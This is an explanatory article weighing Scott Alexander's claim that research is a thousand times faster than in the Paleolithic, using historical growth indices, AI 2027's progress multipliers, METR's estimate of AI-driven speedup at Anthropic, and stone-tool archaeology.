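# Is science already moving at centuries per year compared with the time before farming, and does that tell us anything about future speedups?

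## The claim and the argument it belongs to

Some forecasters expect artificial intelligence (AI) to make scientific research run many times faster than it does today, possibly within a few years. One reply to the many people who find this unbelievable is that research has already sped up enormously since the Stone Age, so another large rise would be more of the same. The writer Scott Alexander made this argument in April 2025 in *2027 Intelligence Explosion*, an episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast. He told the host, Dwarkesh Patel, that research already has something like a thousandfold speedup over the Paleolithic, the age of stone tools that ended at about the time farming began. He said that he and his fellow guest, Daniel Kokotajlo, were claiming only that "it's not going to stop."

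The two guests had come to present AI 2027, a month-by-month scenario of AI development. Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, directs the AI Futures Project, which produced it. The scenario centers on an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems become good enough at AI research to build systems that do it better still, and the cycle speeds up as it repeats. Its measure of speed is a progress multiplier, the number of months of ordinary progress made in one month with AI help. Kokotajlo guessed at a multiplier of 5 for algorithms once AI systems write code better than any human. AI research as a whole would then go only about 2.5 times faster, because the supply of computing power would grow no faster than before. He guessed at 25 for algorithms once AI systems can do the whole research job, and at an overall multiplier in the hundreds, or maybe 1,000, once they outdo the best humans at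 everything.

Patel could accept the 5, but he could not see how it would become 1,000 within about a year. Before going into the details, he raised a more general doubt. He said an intelligence explosion is such a wild thing to expect that one might start by giving it a probability of 0.01% and demand extremely strong evidence before treating it as the most likely outcome.

Alexander answered that "nothing ever happens" is not a neutral starting point. AI has been improving at a steady rate for years, he argued, so anyone who expects nothing to come of it has to assume that the improvement will suddenly stop, and that claim needs its own evidence. (It had not stopped a year later. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI fitted curves to four measures of AI capability and found strong evidence on three of them that progress had sped up.) Kokotajlo then described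 a favourite joke graph of world economic output, which is flat for most of history and shoots up at the end. A person at the top of the spike thinks that life is pretty normal and that talk of digital minds is silly speculation. Alexander then made the same point about research with his remark about the Paleolithic.

Alexander's remark was offhand. He said "like a thousand times" and "or something", named no measure of research and gave no calculation, and the figure would change with the measure. Taken at face value, a multiplier of 1,000 means that one year of research now yields as much as ten centuries did in the Paleolithic. At that rate, everything people worked out between the appearance of *Homo sapiens* and the start of farming, nearly 290,000 years, equals not quite 290 years of research at today's pace. Counting from the first stone tools instead gives about 3,400 years. That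 looks too long, because few people would guess that modern science needs thousands of years to match the hand axe, the campfire and the bow. Either Alexander had the later Paleolithic in mind or, more probably, he just chose a round number.

He also compared two centuries of recorded history. Historians could surely name some advances made between 600 and 700 AD, he said, but the century from 1900 to 2000 was different in kind.

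### A short timeline

The Paleolithic covers nearly all of the time in which humans and their ancestors have had any technology. In *Technology over the long run* (2023), published by Our World in Data, Max Roser draws this history as a spiral in which each turn stands for 200,000 years. Twelve turns separate the first stone tools from the control of fire. Farming, writing and the wheel all came in the last 12,000 years, a small fraction of one turn, so Roser had to unroll the spiral to fit them in.

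| Event | Rough date | Time until the next event listed |
|---|---|---|
| First stone tools | 3.4 million years ago | 2.4 million years |
| Control of fire | 1 million years ago | 700,000 years |
| *Homo sapiens* | 300,000 years ago | 290,000 years |
| Farming | 12,000 years ago | 7,000 years |
| Writing | 5,000 years ago | 4,600 years |
| Modern science | 400 years ago | 150 years |
| Industry | 250 years ago | |

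The shrinking gaps call for a little caution, even though they look like a law, because whoever draws up such a table chooses which inventions to include. But no selection would put as many inventions into an average Paleolithic millennium as into the last two centuries. Alexander's figure of a thousand has to be read against the average pace before farming.

Roser draws a conclusion much like Alexander's but states it less strongly. He writes that intelligence is the main driver of innovation, so if artificial intelligence contributes too, change that now takes decades might happen within a single year.

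### Adams and Kurzweil

The American historian Henry Adams argued this way long before there were computers, in *A Law of Acceleration* (1904), a chapter of his autobiography. He measured social progress by the world's coal output, which, converted to usable power, had doubled roughly every ten years between 1840 and 1900. He checked this rate against steamships. In 1905 a passenger could cross the ocean on a 30,000-horsepower ship, and halving that figure for each earlier decade gave 234 horsepower for 1835, which he thought accurate enough.

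Working backwards from there, he kept the ten-year doubling as far back as 1820, proposed a doubling time of 25 or 50 years for the eighteenth century, and carried the slower rate back to 1400. Before 1400 progress became almost too slight to measure, but Adams saw no sign that it had ever stopped. "A stone arrowhead is as convincing as a steam-engine," he wrote. He also claimed that the forces at work in society and their complications had multiplied a thousand times or more since 1800, which is consistent with ten doublings in a century, a factor of 1,024. When a quantity doubles at a steady rate, the amount added each year grows in proportion to the total, so a thousandfold rise in power also means a thousandfold rise in the pace at which power increases.

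Adams complained that fifty years earlier science had taken for granted that the acceleration could not last, a view that is still familiar. But he had doubts of his own. His measurements covered coal and steamships in the nineteenth century, and he admitted that for earlier periods "theory may assume what it likes". He also wondered whether the human mind might behave like a vegetable, in which case "it must reach its limits of growth." He was bolder in a 1909 essay. According to *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025), a history of such predictions, he wrote there that progress would come to resemble a straight line to infinity by 2025 at the latest, which did not happen.

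The inventor Ray Kurzweil gave the argument its modern form. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) he told readers to expect about 20,000 years of progress in the twenty-first century, measured at the rate of 2001. This sounds like a flourish, but it is compound growth. Kurzweil held that the rate of progress doubles every decade. Count the first decade of the century at twice the starting rate, the second at four times, and so on up to the tenth at 1,024 times, and the total comes to 20,460 years. The same count yields his other headline figure, a century of progress in only 25 calendar years: 20 years' worth in the first decade, 40 in the second, and 40 more in the next five years. (Kurzweil wrote in January 2001, so his century of progress has now fallen due. Whether it arrived depends on what one counts.)

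Like Adams, Kurzweil extended the curve back into prehistory. By his account, the earliest steps in technology, such as sharp edges and fire, took tens of thousands of years, with hardly any noticeable change in a millennium. By 1000 AD a fundamental change of method took a century or two. The nineteenth century, he claimed, saw more technological change than the nine centuries before it. These are impressions, and the earliest is far off, since on Roser's timeline the step from stone tools to fire alone took 2.4 million years. Correcting that error would strengthen Kurzweil's case, because a slower start makes the later acceleration steeper.

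Kurzweil then asked what a thousand scientists could do if each were a thousand times more intelligent than today's and worked a thousand times faster. "One year would be like a millennium," he answered. This is the same factor of a thousand that Alexander puts between the Paleolithic and the present, but Kurzweil puts it between the present and a world of machine researchers.

People who write about fast AI progress now often count progress in years or centuries at some fixed pace, though nobody in these texts uses the exact phrase "centuries per year". *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) has a chapter called "A century in a decade". Alexander told Patel to think of AI 2027 as a forecast for 2070 or 2100 in which the last 50 to 70 years all happen during 2027 and 2028.

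### The argument in four premises

On the podcast the argument went by in a few sentences. Written out, it needs four premises:

1. Progress is now far faster than it was before farming.
2. So large rises in the pace of progress are possible.
3. What caused the earlier rises can operate again, through AI.
4. No ceiling is near enough to prevent it.

The argument concludes that AI could bring another large rise in the pace of research. The fact that the pace has changed by a large factor before is enough to answer someone who thinks such changes don't happen. Patel's position was subtler, and he immediately replied that the earlier transitions had been smoother than the one his guests were predicting. To support a forecast of another rise, the argument also has to identify a cause that can act again and show that there is still room for research to speed up.

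Alexander told Patel that progress used to speed up because more people produced more ideas, which led to more people. This loop stalled when birth rates fell around 1960, and he argued that AIs able to do research would restart it, because a company can copy them. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, he describes a narrower loop inside AI companies, in which AIs that are better at research get more out of the same computers and so produce even better AIs. Sceptics object that new algorithms require experiments, so a shortage of computers would limit what the extra intelligence could achieve. Alexander grants that this objection has some force but thinks it is not decisive, partly because of a survey that asked human AI researchers how much faster they would work with many AI assistants and no additional computing power. Most answered "somewhat faster", and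 the AI 2027 scenario gets its speed by compounding many such modest gains.

The most common objection to the whole argument is that growth follows an S-curve, which starts slowly, steepens, and then flattens towards a limit. Adam Becker makes this objection in *Machines of Loving Grace*, a chapter of his 2025 book *More Everything Forever*, using an illustration borrowed from Kurzweil. Lily pads that keep doubling can go from covering 1% of a pond to covering all of it in a few weeks, but then they have no room left to grow. Becker holds that every exponential trend ends this way, so any forecast that extends one indefinitely is certain to be wrong.

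A critic who makes this objection rejects only the fourth premise. They can accept the thousandfold rise since the Paleolithic, and even that AI could do the work of many researchers, and still hold that the remaining discoveries are too few or take too much work for the extra effort to matter much. But the objection contradicts the fourth premise only if the limits are close. Both sides agree that limits exist somewhere. Kurzweil agrees that progress in each technology levels off, but argues that a new technology then takes over, so that overall progress keeps climbing through a series of S-curves. His longest-running critic, the forecaster Theodore Modis, thinks that what Kurzweil takes for endless exponential growth is the middle of one large S-curve. Fisher and Severini report that Kurzweil thinks he and Modis disagree only about how long the curves will take to level off.

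Alexander makes the same concession in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a blog post of May 2026 ("sigmoid" is another word for an S-curve). He calls it technically true that all exponentials eventually flatten, but complains that people who repeat this rarely explain why the flattening should start now. He had made a similar concession to Patel a year earlier, saying that some models of economic history imply growth that shoots to infinity, but that he and Kokotajlo expected the next speedup to run into bottlenecks as the earlier ones had. He was also less confident than "it's not going to stop" suggests, since later in that conversation he gave only about a 20% chance that events would move as fast as the scenario.

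## What "a century of progress per year" means

A rate of progress is how much a measure of knowledge or technology changes in a year, so it can't be calculated until someone names the measure, and Alexander didn't name one. A progress multiplier divides one such rate by another, so it also needs a slower period as the baseline. People also tend to choose, without noticing, whether to compare the amounts added each year or the percentage growth.

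An invented index shows how much these choices matter. Suppose technology stood at 1 about 50,000 years ago and then rose like this:

| Period | Length | Index | Points gained per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 40,000 years | 1 to 2 | 0.000025 | 40,000 years |
| Farming | 10,000 years | 2 to 64 | 0.0062 | 2,000 years |
| Industry | 200 years | 64 to 2,048 | 9.92 | 40 years |

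By percentage growth, the industrial period is 1,000 times as fast as the foraging period, since the index doubles in 40 years instead of 40,000, and 50 times as fast as the farming period. By points gained per year, it is about 400,000 times as fast as the foraging period and 1,600 times as fast as the farming period. Readers therefore learn very little from a speedup figure unless they know which measure and which earlier period it uses.

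Sometimes the choice between the two methods determines whether progress appears to have sped up at all. In Henry Adams's coal power example, the amount added each year rose a thousandfold in a century, and this acceleration impressed him. But growth was about 7% a year throughout, so the multiplier in percentage terms is 1.

For most purposes percentages are the better choice, because nobody knows what the natural scale for technology is. Suppose a second historian prefers to square every value of the invented index. Every doubling time halves, so the ratios between them stay the same and the percentage multiplier is still 1,000. The multiplier based on points goes from 400,000 to about 280 million. (Counting points does make sense for things that come in units, such as chemical elements discovered.)

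### Two measures of the long run

The economic historian Brad DeLong, in *The False Calm Before Steam*, offers an index of technology that reaches back 75,000 years. He multiplies average income per head by the square root of world population:

H = income per head × √population

H doubles if income doubles while population stays the same, or if population quadruples while income stays the same. Population matters because more people have to share the same land and resources, so they can only maintain their incomes by using better methods. DeLong uses the square root of population as a compromise, since each extra person uses up resources but also works and thinks. He writes that he doesn't hold firmly to this choice, and he calls the results guesses.

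The weight given to population matters a great deal, though. With no weight on population, the index is income per head, which hardly moved before the industrial age. The early rate of progress is then roughly zero, and dividing by it can give an arbitrarily large multiplier. The economist Steven Landsburg had written that "nothing happened" for 99,800 years after modern humans emerged. DeLong replied that people's capabilities did improve, but the gains went into feeding more people. With full weight on population, the index becomes total world output.

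He sets H at 1 in 1870. In a second newsletter, *Tuesday Economic Growth Blogging*, he estimates that H rose 12.5-fold from 3000 BC to 1870 and has risen 27-fold since. That averages about 0.05% a year before 1870 and 2.1% a year after it, a multiplier of about 40. So technology now advances about as much in one year as it did in 40 years during most of the farming era, which is less than half a century of progress per year.

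Before farming the pace was much slower. DeLong estimates that H grew by 0.002% a year between 48,000 and 8000 BC, and against that baseline the multiplier is about 1,000. This matches Alexander's number, which gives him some support, but the match is partly luck. In the preceding 25,000 years H grew by 0.009% a year, more than four times as fast, which would lower the multiplier to about 230. That earlier period begins at what DeLong labels a population bottleneck, and his formula counts the population's recovery as better technology. Taking the two periods together gives a multiplier of about 450.

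The same figures bear on Alexander's other comparison, between the seventh century and the twentieth. DeLong's rate for the years 150 to 800 is 0.007%, which makes the modern pace about 300 times as fast. (The rounded levels he prints for those two dates imply a rate nearer 0.01% and a multiplier of about 200, a fair indication of how precise any of this is.)

All of these comparisons are in percentages. In points, H gained 0.034 in the 40,000 years before 8000 BC and has gained about 26 since 1870, so the multiplier for points gained per year is about 200,000.

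In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), the economist Robin Hanson instead measured total world output, going back two million years. He fitted two models to this record, each made up of a few periods of steady growth. In one, output doubles every 230,000 years among foragers and every 15 years in the industrial economy. In the other, which he prefers, the doubling times are 224,000 and 6.3 years.

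| Measure | Slower period | Faster period | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeLong's H | 3000 BC to 1870: 0.05% a year | Since 1870: 2.1% a year | about 40 |
| DeLong's H | 48,000 to 8000 BC: 0.002% a year | Since 1870: 2.1% a year | about 1,000 |
| World output, simpler model | Foraging: doubles in 230,000 years | Industry: doubles in 15 years | about 15,000 |
| World output, Hanson's preferred model | Foraging: doubles in 224,000 years | Industry: doubles in 6.3 years | about 36,000 |

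The last row overstates the speedup because it assumes that world output doubles every 6.3 years, which nobody has observed. Hanson's model was still approaching that pace, and he put the actual doubling time in 2000 at roughly 15 years. Even that now looks fast. The blog post *Hyperbolic growth* lists the doublings of world output since the year 0, and the quickest, which ended in 1975, took 15 years. The next took 20, and the one after that was taking longer still. With a doubling time of 20 years, Hanson's forager figure gives a multiplier of about 11,000.

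This is still more than ten times what DeLong's index gives for the late Paleolithic, mostly because Hanson's foraging period starts well over a million years before *Homo sapiens*. His foragers' output grows by about 0.0003% a year, roughly a seventh of DeLong's rate for the last 40,000 years before farming.

A larger problem with using output to measure progress is that it includes population growth. If twice as many people do exactly what their parents did, on twice as much land, output doubles without anyone learning anything new. In the foraging period, nearly all growth in output was population growth. Hanson replaced the oldest part of an earlier series by DeLong with two population estimates, based partly on genetic evidence: about 10,000 people two million years ago, and about half a million some 750,000 years ago. That is between five and six doublings in 1.25 million years, or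 about 220,000 years each, which is close to his fitted figure. The calculation includes no measure of tools or techniques. Income per head was roughly constant at subsistence level, so output follows the number of people, and Hanson says that this number reflected the colonising of new areas as well as better technology.

Output may also miss some modern progress. For example, *Historical economic growth trends*, by the research group AI Impacts, uses a version of DeLong's output figures that isn't adjusted for the greater variety of goods. Such figures include nothing extra for the fact that poor people can now buy antibiotics, which even the rich couldn't buy in 1800. So the figures in the tens of thousands are multipliers for the size of the human economy and shouldn't be read as multipliers for technology, let alone science.

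### Science and technology

Alexander spoke of a speedup in research, but before farming there were no journals, laboratories or professional researchers. Scientific journals and societies date from the seventeenth century. Citing the historian of science Derek de Solla Price, Hanson reports that the number of journals doubled about every 30 years between 1650 and 1750 and about every 15 years after that. "Important" discoveries doubled every 20 years and the number of American engineers every 10. Each of these could measure modern science or its workforce, but none has a usable Paleolithic value for comparison.

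What one can compare over the whole span is practical technique, meaning how people got food, made things and kept warm. Paleolithic people worked out a lot of it. A reader who commented on DeLong's post listed rope, nets, clothing and a lunar calendar for predicting animal migrations, with dates he admitted were bogus, and added that little of this shows up in the fossil record. DeLong's index registers such inventions only through the number of people they helped to feed. (Archaeologists have tried to measure the pace more directly, from stone tools.)

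The index also leaves out much of what people now mean by science. It covers techniques in use around the world, so a discovery adds nothing until somebody applies it, and an old method adds something whenever it spreads to a new country. A proof in pure mathematics might never add anything. DeLong also limits the index to necessities and conveniences, leaving out luxuries, culture and the means by which some people dominate others, because he has found no way to put even rough numbers on them. A multiplier of 1,000 on his index is therefore evidence about the techniques that provide necessities and conveniences. The growth of human understanding since the Stone Age could be much more or less than that, and no one has a measure that would settle it.

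### AI 2027's multipliers

By the time Alexander mentioned his thousandfold speedup, he and Kokotajlo were already using "multiplier" to mean something else. AI 2027's multiplier covers only progress in AI software, and its baseline is a hypothetical present. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) define that baseline in *Takeoff Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario. They imagine two versions of the leading AI company, neither of which gets much more computing power. The first is banned from using any AI newer than 2024 to speed up its work, and the second is not. The multiplier is the second version's speed divided by the first's.

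This definition is simpler than any comparison with the Stone Age because both versions of the company start from the same level of technology, so it hardly matters whether one compares amounts or percentages. However, its baseline can't be observed, because nobody runs the company under the ban.

The figures Kokotajlo quoted to Patel, 5 for superhuman coding and 25 for a fully automated researcher, come from this forecast. Both assume many copies of AIs that work much faster than people. The forecast gives 250 for an AI vastly better than any human at AI research and 2,000 for one vastly better at every cognitive task.

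To get the 5, Kokotajlo and Lifland multiplied their guesses about several ways that fast, cheap coding would speed up research. For instance, letting the most valuable project use all the computers for a while might speed research up by a factor of 1.5 to 3, and running smaller experiments might speed it up by 1.2 to 2. The product was 5.8, and they settled on 5. The same method gave 417 for the next stage, which they thought was too high, so they relied on surveys instead.

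In one of those calculations, every researcher works 30 times faster. Each then has only a thirtieth as much computing power per hour of thought, which would cut progress per hour of thought to 22% of normal, according to an estimate based on informal polls. Thirty times 22% is about 7. The calculation multiplies this by 3 for having 30 times as many workers and by 2.5 for making all of them as good as the best. It then roughly halves the result because copies of one AI share the same blind spots, giving 26. An estimate based on a separate survey was 24.

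The two larger figures are much more speculative. Kokotajlo and Lifland asked eight friends who had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind how much faster a company would go if everyone in it were as good as its best researcher instead of its median one. Judgement about which experiments to run accounted for a factor of 3.25. They placed the superintelligent researcher two such steps above the best human. Since 3.25 squared is about 10, this raises the multiplier from 25 to 250, and a further factor of 8 gives 2,000. The method extrapolates from differences between colleagues at two companies to AIs that nobody has built. They say that the forecast relies heavily on intuition. The same team's later *AI Futures Model* (AI Futures Project, 2025) has a slower median path from superhuman coding to superintelligence. It also renames the multiplier "AI software R&D uplift", which is harder to confuse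 with a comparison to prehistory.

Some multipliers of this general kind now come from real data. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks in 2026 examining Anthropic's internal research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports METR's finding that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's overall estimate as about 2 relative to the period from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3.

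Here the measure and baseline are explicit, and the result is roughly two years of progress per year. This is not exactly the same measure as AI 2027's multiplier, because METR compared Anthropic with its own past, and benchmark scores reflect added computing power as well as better algorithms. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI.

In the same investigation, Anthropic's staff gave a far larger number, estimating in informal polls that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because a person can work much faster without the whole company speeding up as much. The AI 2027 team's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) tracks another quantity, the speedup of software engineers at AI companies, for which Kokotajlo's median estimate was 2. So even within one industry and one year, an estimate of how many times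 faster AI makes people can be 2 or 12, depending on which people it covers and what they are doing.

### Whose century?

The amount of progress in a century varies enormously by era. By DeLong's figures, technology improved by about 0.2% per century in the late Paleolithic. At the average pace since 1870, the same improvement takes about five weeks. If "centuries per year" means Paleolithic centuries, technology has been moving at about ten centuries per year for a long time, and people have been able to live with that pace.

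A century at the modern pace multiplies technology by about eight. The twentieth century began without aeroplanes or antibiotics and ended with the web and a nearly complete draft of the human genome. To fit that much progress into one year, technology would have to double every four months. Alexander says progress is already a thousand times faster than in the late Paleolithic, so another hundredfold speedup would make it about 100,000 times faster. The hundredfold speedup is a smaller ratio than the thousandfold one, but it would bring an enormous change in what people can do from one year to the next. Accepting that the thousandfold speedup has happened doesn't commit anyone to expecting the hundredfold one.

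AI 2027 uses "century" in a third sense. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that human researchers would need 95 years to get from an AI that is superhuman at AI research to one that is superhuman at everything, and that AI would cut this to about two months. The 95 years assume a research staff that never grows and a fixed supply of computers, so they aren't comparable to the twentieth century, when science had ever more people and better equipment. The estimate is also extremely uncertain, with an 80% interval from 2.4 years to a million.

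Kokotajlo and Lifland point out another problem with very large multipliers. If AI eventually makes discoveries that unaided humans could never have made, no number of human years would equal one AI year, and the multiplier in that field would be infinite. They say they aren't sure how to handle this. Comparing modern research with the Paleolithic raises the same problem. A thousand more years of Stone Age life would not have produced a transistor, so it is unclear what it means to say that a year of modern research is worth a thousand Stone Age years.

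## How fast technology changed before farming

DeLong's figures for the Stone Age are guesses based largely on population, but archaeologists can study stone tools from that time directly. Chipped stone hardly decays, and people and their ancestors worked it for more than three million years, so it is the only technology anyone can trace from its beginnings to the start of farming. Comparing stone tools across periods is also fairly safe because, as Paige and Perreault (2023) point out in *A Dataset Describing the Manufacturing of Stone Tools Over 3 Million Years*, toolmakers always worked under the same physical constraints and mostly wanted their tools for the same jobs of cutting, scraping and piercing.

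### From flakes to microliths

Archaeologists often sort the record into five "modes", a scheme that goes back to the prehistorian Grahame Clark. The later dates are rough.

| Mode | What toolmakers did | Start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Struck sharp flakes off a cobble | 2.6 million years ago, with a few tools from 3.3 million |
| 2 | Flaked a stone on both faces, as in a hand axe | 1.6 million years ago |
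| 3 | Prepared a core so that the next blow would free a flake of a planned shape (the Levallois method) | At least 300,000 years ago |
| 4 | Struck long, narrow blades one after another from a core | Common from about 50,000 years ago |
| 5 | Made microliths, small pieces to set into a handle or shaft | Common in the last 25,000 years |

Muller and Clarkson (2016), in *Identifying Major Transitions in the Evolution of Lithic Cutting Edge Production Rates*, set out this scheme but warn that the real history branched and reversed. Blades, for example, appear long before mode 4 is supposed to begin, and in many regions they disappear and return. Still, the gaps between new methods were very long. Hand axes stayed in use for more than a million years, until 300,000 to 200,000 years ago. Because they lasted so long, *The acheulean handaxe* compares making them to birdsong and suggests that the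 behaviour was partly genetic.

Muller and Clarkson measured this sequence by remaking the tools. An expert stone-chipper and a less experienced one used eight techniques on 44 pieces of Texan flint, and the researchers measured the sharp edge of every flake larger than 2 cm. Smashing a small core on an anvil, one of the oldest techniques, gave 10.4 mm of cutting edge per gram of stone. The Levallois method gave 21.8 mm. Pressing blades off a core with a tool braced against the chest, which nobody did before the Upper Paleolithic (the last part of the Old Stone Age, from about 50,000 years ago), gave 25.9 mm. The newsletter Roots of Progress cites this rise from 10 to 25 mm as measurable progress in the Stone Age.

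This progress was very slow. A rise from 10.4 to 25.9 mm is a factor of 2.5, or 1.32 doublings, which over 2.6 million years gives a doubling time of about two million years. Even that may be too fast, because it starts from the least efficient of the early techniques. Muller and Clarkson's average across all the early techniques was 16.1 mm, against 24.2 mm for the latest group, which gives a doubling time of over four million years. No single technique beat another by a statistically significant margin. As a group, the earliest techniques were significantly less efficient than the later ones, but the gap between the Middle and Upper Paleolithic groups could be chance.

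A double-edged razor blade has well over 100 mm of cutting edge per gram, about two doublings since farming began. That is roughly one doubling every 6,000 years, a few hundred times faster than before farming, when a doubling took about two million years. Very little of the effort of the last 12,000 years has gone into making knives lighter, however. DeLong's index currently doubles about every 33 years, which would make the multiplier 60,000, but that calculation mixes two different measures.

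Stone Age toolmakers didn't always try to save stone. In *Two million years of flaking stone and the evolutionary efficiency of stone tool technology*, Režek, Dibble and colleagues (2018) measured 18,000 flakes from 81 collections (19,000 before a 2019 *Author Correction* removed some duplicates). They found that people came to produce more sharp edge, and that their output then became more variable. According to the University of Wollongong's *On the cutting-edge of stone-age technology*, Neanderthals sometimes chose large, thick flakes that gave less edge, which they carried around and maintained to make them last.

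In *Delayed increase in stone tool cutting-edge productivity at the Middle-Upper Paleolithic transition*, Kadowaki, Wakano and colleagues (2024) measured more than 5,000 stone pieces from five rock shelters in southern Jordan. They found that efficiency, measured as the length of cutting edge per gram of stone, fell at the start of the Upper Paleolithic, a period that textbooks used to call a revolution. It rose only later, when people began making very small blades. Kadowaki and colleagues warn against treating this measure as a score for technological progress, because a heavier tool can be the sensible choice for someone who has to resharpen it while travelling.

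### Counting the steps

A tool's edge is also a poor guide to how hard the tool was to invent. Paige and Perreault (2024), in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, therefore counted the steps needed to make each kind of tool. They were looking for the start of cumulative culture, in which each generation adds to what it learned from earlier ones, until people use techniques that nobody could have invented alone.

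The researchers studied 62 toolmaking sequences from 57 sites, according to ScienceAlert's *A critical boom in technology*. Their previously published dataset lists 33 possible steps, such as heating the stone, grinding it or preparing the surface to be struck. They used published site reports to record which steps were present in each sequence.

As a baseline for how many steps a toolmaker could manage without inherited knowledge, they used the tools of chimpanzees and other primates, experiments in which untrained people chipped stone, and stone flaked at random. These took one to six steps. Each maker could have reinvented a tool within that range, but a tool far above it probably depended on teaching or copying.

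The oldest tools fall well within the baseline. From 3.3 to 1.8 million years ago, toolmaking took 2 to 4 steps. Scientific American's *Humans Started Passing Down Knowledge to Future Generations 600,000 Years Ago* gives the example of a three-step flake from Ethiopia. From 1.8 million to about 600,000 years ago, toolmaking took 4 to 7 steps, barely more than beginners manage. After that, the range widened to 5 to 18 steps, according to ASU News' *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024), and Paige and Perreault conclude that our ancestors relied on cumulative culture by then.

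If that is right, most of the time since the first stone tools is a poor baseline for a claim about research. For more than two million years, toolmakers may have added almost nothing to what their parents knew, and including those years in an average for the Paleolithic makes its later part look slower than it was. The most complex tools went from four steps to seven between 1.8 million and 600,000 years ago, a doubling time of about 1.5 million years. Neanderthal tools took up to 13 steps. That rise from seven to 13 took roughly half a million years, so the doubling time fell to about 600,000 years.

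These calculations are rough, and the method has some built-in limits. A step counts once however often the maker repeats it, and no tool can score above 33. The collection also has large gaps, with no sites from South America, Asia or West Africa. Most of the sites in the larger dataset date from the last few thousand years, and a bigger sample is likelier to include an extreme case, so some of the late rise may come from having more late tools to look at. (It also means that some of the most complex tools come from after the start of farming, which is why the Neanderthal figure is the safer one to use here.)

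The estimated date has also changed. In his 2022 dissertation, *The Evolution of Stone Tool Traditions*, Paige compared nearly 1,200 collections and concluded that human ancestors relied on cumulative culture by about two million years ago. He found the best evidence for a change of pace within the last million years but thought that dating errors could affect the result. Sudden jumps are also suspect more generally because, as *Game-Changing Innovations* describes, gradual change can look abrupt when few traces of it survive. Newer finds fit a late date reasonably well. *Late Acheulian stone-working by the riverbank*, a December 2025 study of the site of Jaljulia in Israel, describes late hand axes from which toolmakers had struck flakes of a planned shape. The researchers had earlier proposed such pieces as evidence of cumulative culture near the end of the hand-axe period.

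### Time-span bias

Rates averaged over long intervals tend to look slower than rates measured over short ones, even when nothing has sped up. This is a deeper problem for comparing a million years of stone tools with a century or two of modern industry.

Suppose the people of one valley improve their fishing nets for 500 years, until a day's work brings in twice as many fish. Then a drought scatters them, and over the next 500 years they lose nearly all of the gain, ending 1% above where they started. The same thing happens every thousand years. An archaeologist who measures one 500-year period of improvement finds that technique improves by 0.14% a year. Another, who has only the first and last nets from a span of 100,000 years, finds 0.001% a year, because a hundred gains of 1% compound to a factor of 2.7. Both rates are correct, but the second is about 140 times lower because it includes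 the periods of loss.

Over a long interval, rises and falls cancel out while the number of years grows, so the average rate of change shrinks. Archaeologists can seldom choose the interval. Older remains are scarcer and further apart in time, so old rates are usually averages over long intervals. Plotting them beside recent rates will show an acceleration whether or not there was one.

The geologist Peter Sadler showed in 1981 that mud and sand seem to build up more slowly the longer the period measured, because rivers and seas sometimes stop depositing them or wash them away. In 1983, the palaeontologist Philip Gingerich reported the same pattern for the sizes and shapes of fossil animals. Perreault (2012), in *The Pace of Cultural Evolution*, then tested for it in human technology. He collected 573 rates of change from the archaeological literature, for measurements such as the length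 of arrowheads, the thickness of pots and the depth of dwellings dug into the ground.

Perreault's data show the same pattern. The typical rate of change falls in proportion to the time interval raised to the power 0.6, so change looks about four times slower when measured over an interval ten times longer. A typical measurement changes by 2.2% over one year and by 42% over a thousand years. If the yearly changes all went in the same direction, they would compound to a factor of about three billion over a thousand years, so nearly all of them must cancel out. Perreault concludes that this bias at least partly explains why change in the archaeological record seems to speed up towards the present.

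Perreault's formula can be used to estimate how much of Alexander's thousandfold speedup could be an illusion. DeLong's late Paleolithic period covers 40,000 years and his modern one about 150. Because the first is some 270 times as long, its rate would look 28 times slower under the formula even if the real pace were the same. Dividing 1,000 by 28 leaves a speedup of about 35 times.

That is probably close to the most the bias could do, and the true correction may be much smaller. Perreault measured dimensions and ignored the direction of change, so a pot that gets thicker and then thinner counts as changing twice, though nobody has learned anything. None of his artefacts has a history of 40,000 years, so the calculation also applies his formula far beyond the periods he measured. And the average over those 40,000 years is the right measure of how much technique people had gained by the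 end. Gains they lost along the way shouldn't count towards that, so for that question the thousandfold figure needs no correction.

The modern period has the opposite weakness, because it is a single short interval in which things went well. The best 150 years of the Paleolithic might also look like rapid progress if picked out on their own. But the modern rise is far too large to be just another good spell. By Perreault's formula, a typical measurement changes by about 18% in 150 years, while DeLong's index has risen 27-fold since 1870.

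The bias is a bigger problem for claims of acceleration within the Stone Age. DeLong's growth rate for the late Paleolithic is seven times Hanson's rate for foragers. But Hanson's interval is about fifty times as long, and Perreault's formula predicts a tenfold difference from that alone, so averaging could explain the entire apparent speedup.

Both of those series depend on population, which behaves the same way. Present-day hunter-gatherer populations often grow quickly. At 0.5% a year, a group doubles in 139 years. *Why are population growth rate estimates of past and present hunter-gatherers so different?* (Tallavaara and Jorgensen, 2021) compares such figures with archaeological estimates, which are lower by orders of magnitude. UC Santa Barbara's *The Population Paradox* describes a study that attributes most of the gap to occasional catastrophes, which wiped out the gains of good years.

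### What rotted and what people forgot

Stone is also only a small part of what Paleolithic people made. The anthropologist Alex Mesoudi, who wasn't involved in Paige and Perreault's study, told Scientific American that ropes, nets and wooden structures might go back further than 600,000 years without leaving any trace. Paige and Perreault also allow for early social and foraging skills that are "archaeologically invisible". Learning which roots were poisonous until soaked, for example, was as useful a discovery as a new kind of scraper, but it usually left nothing for archaeologists to dig up.

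Missing evidence makes the measured growth rate wrong only if the lost techniques grew in number faster or slower than the surviving ones. If stone tools had always made up a tenth of all technology, the total would be ten times the stone-tool count in every period, and both would grow at the same percentage rate. The lost techniques may well have grown faster in the later Paleolithic, when people had moved into cold regions and needed sewn clothing and better shelter.

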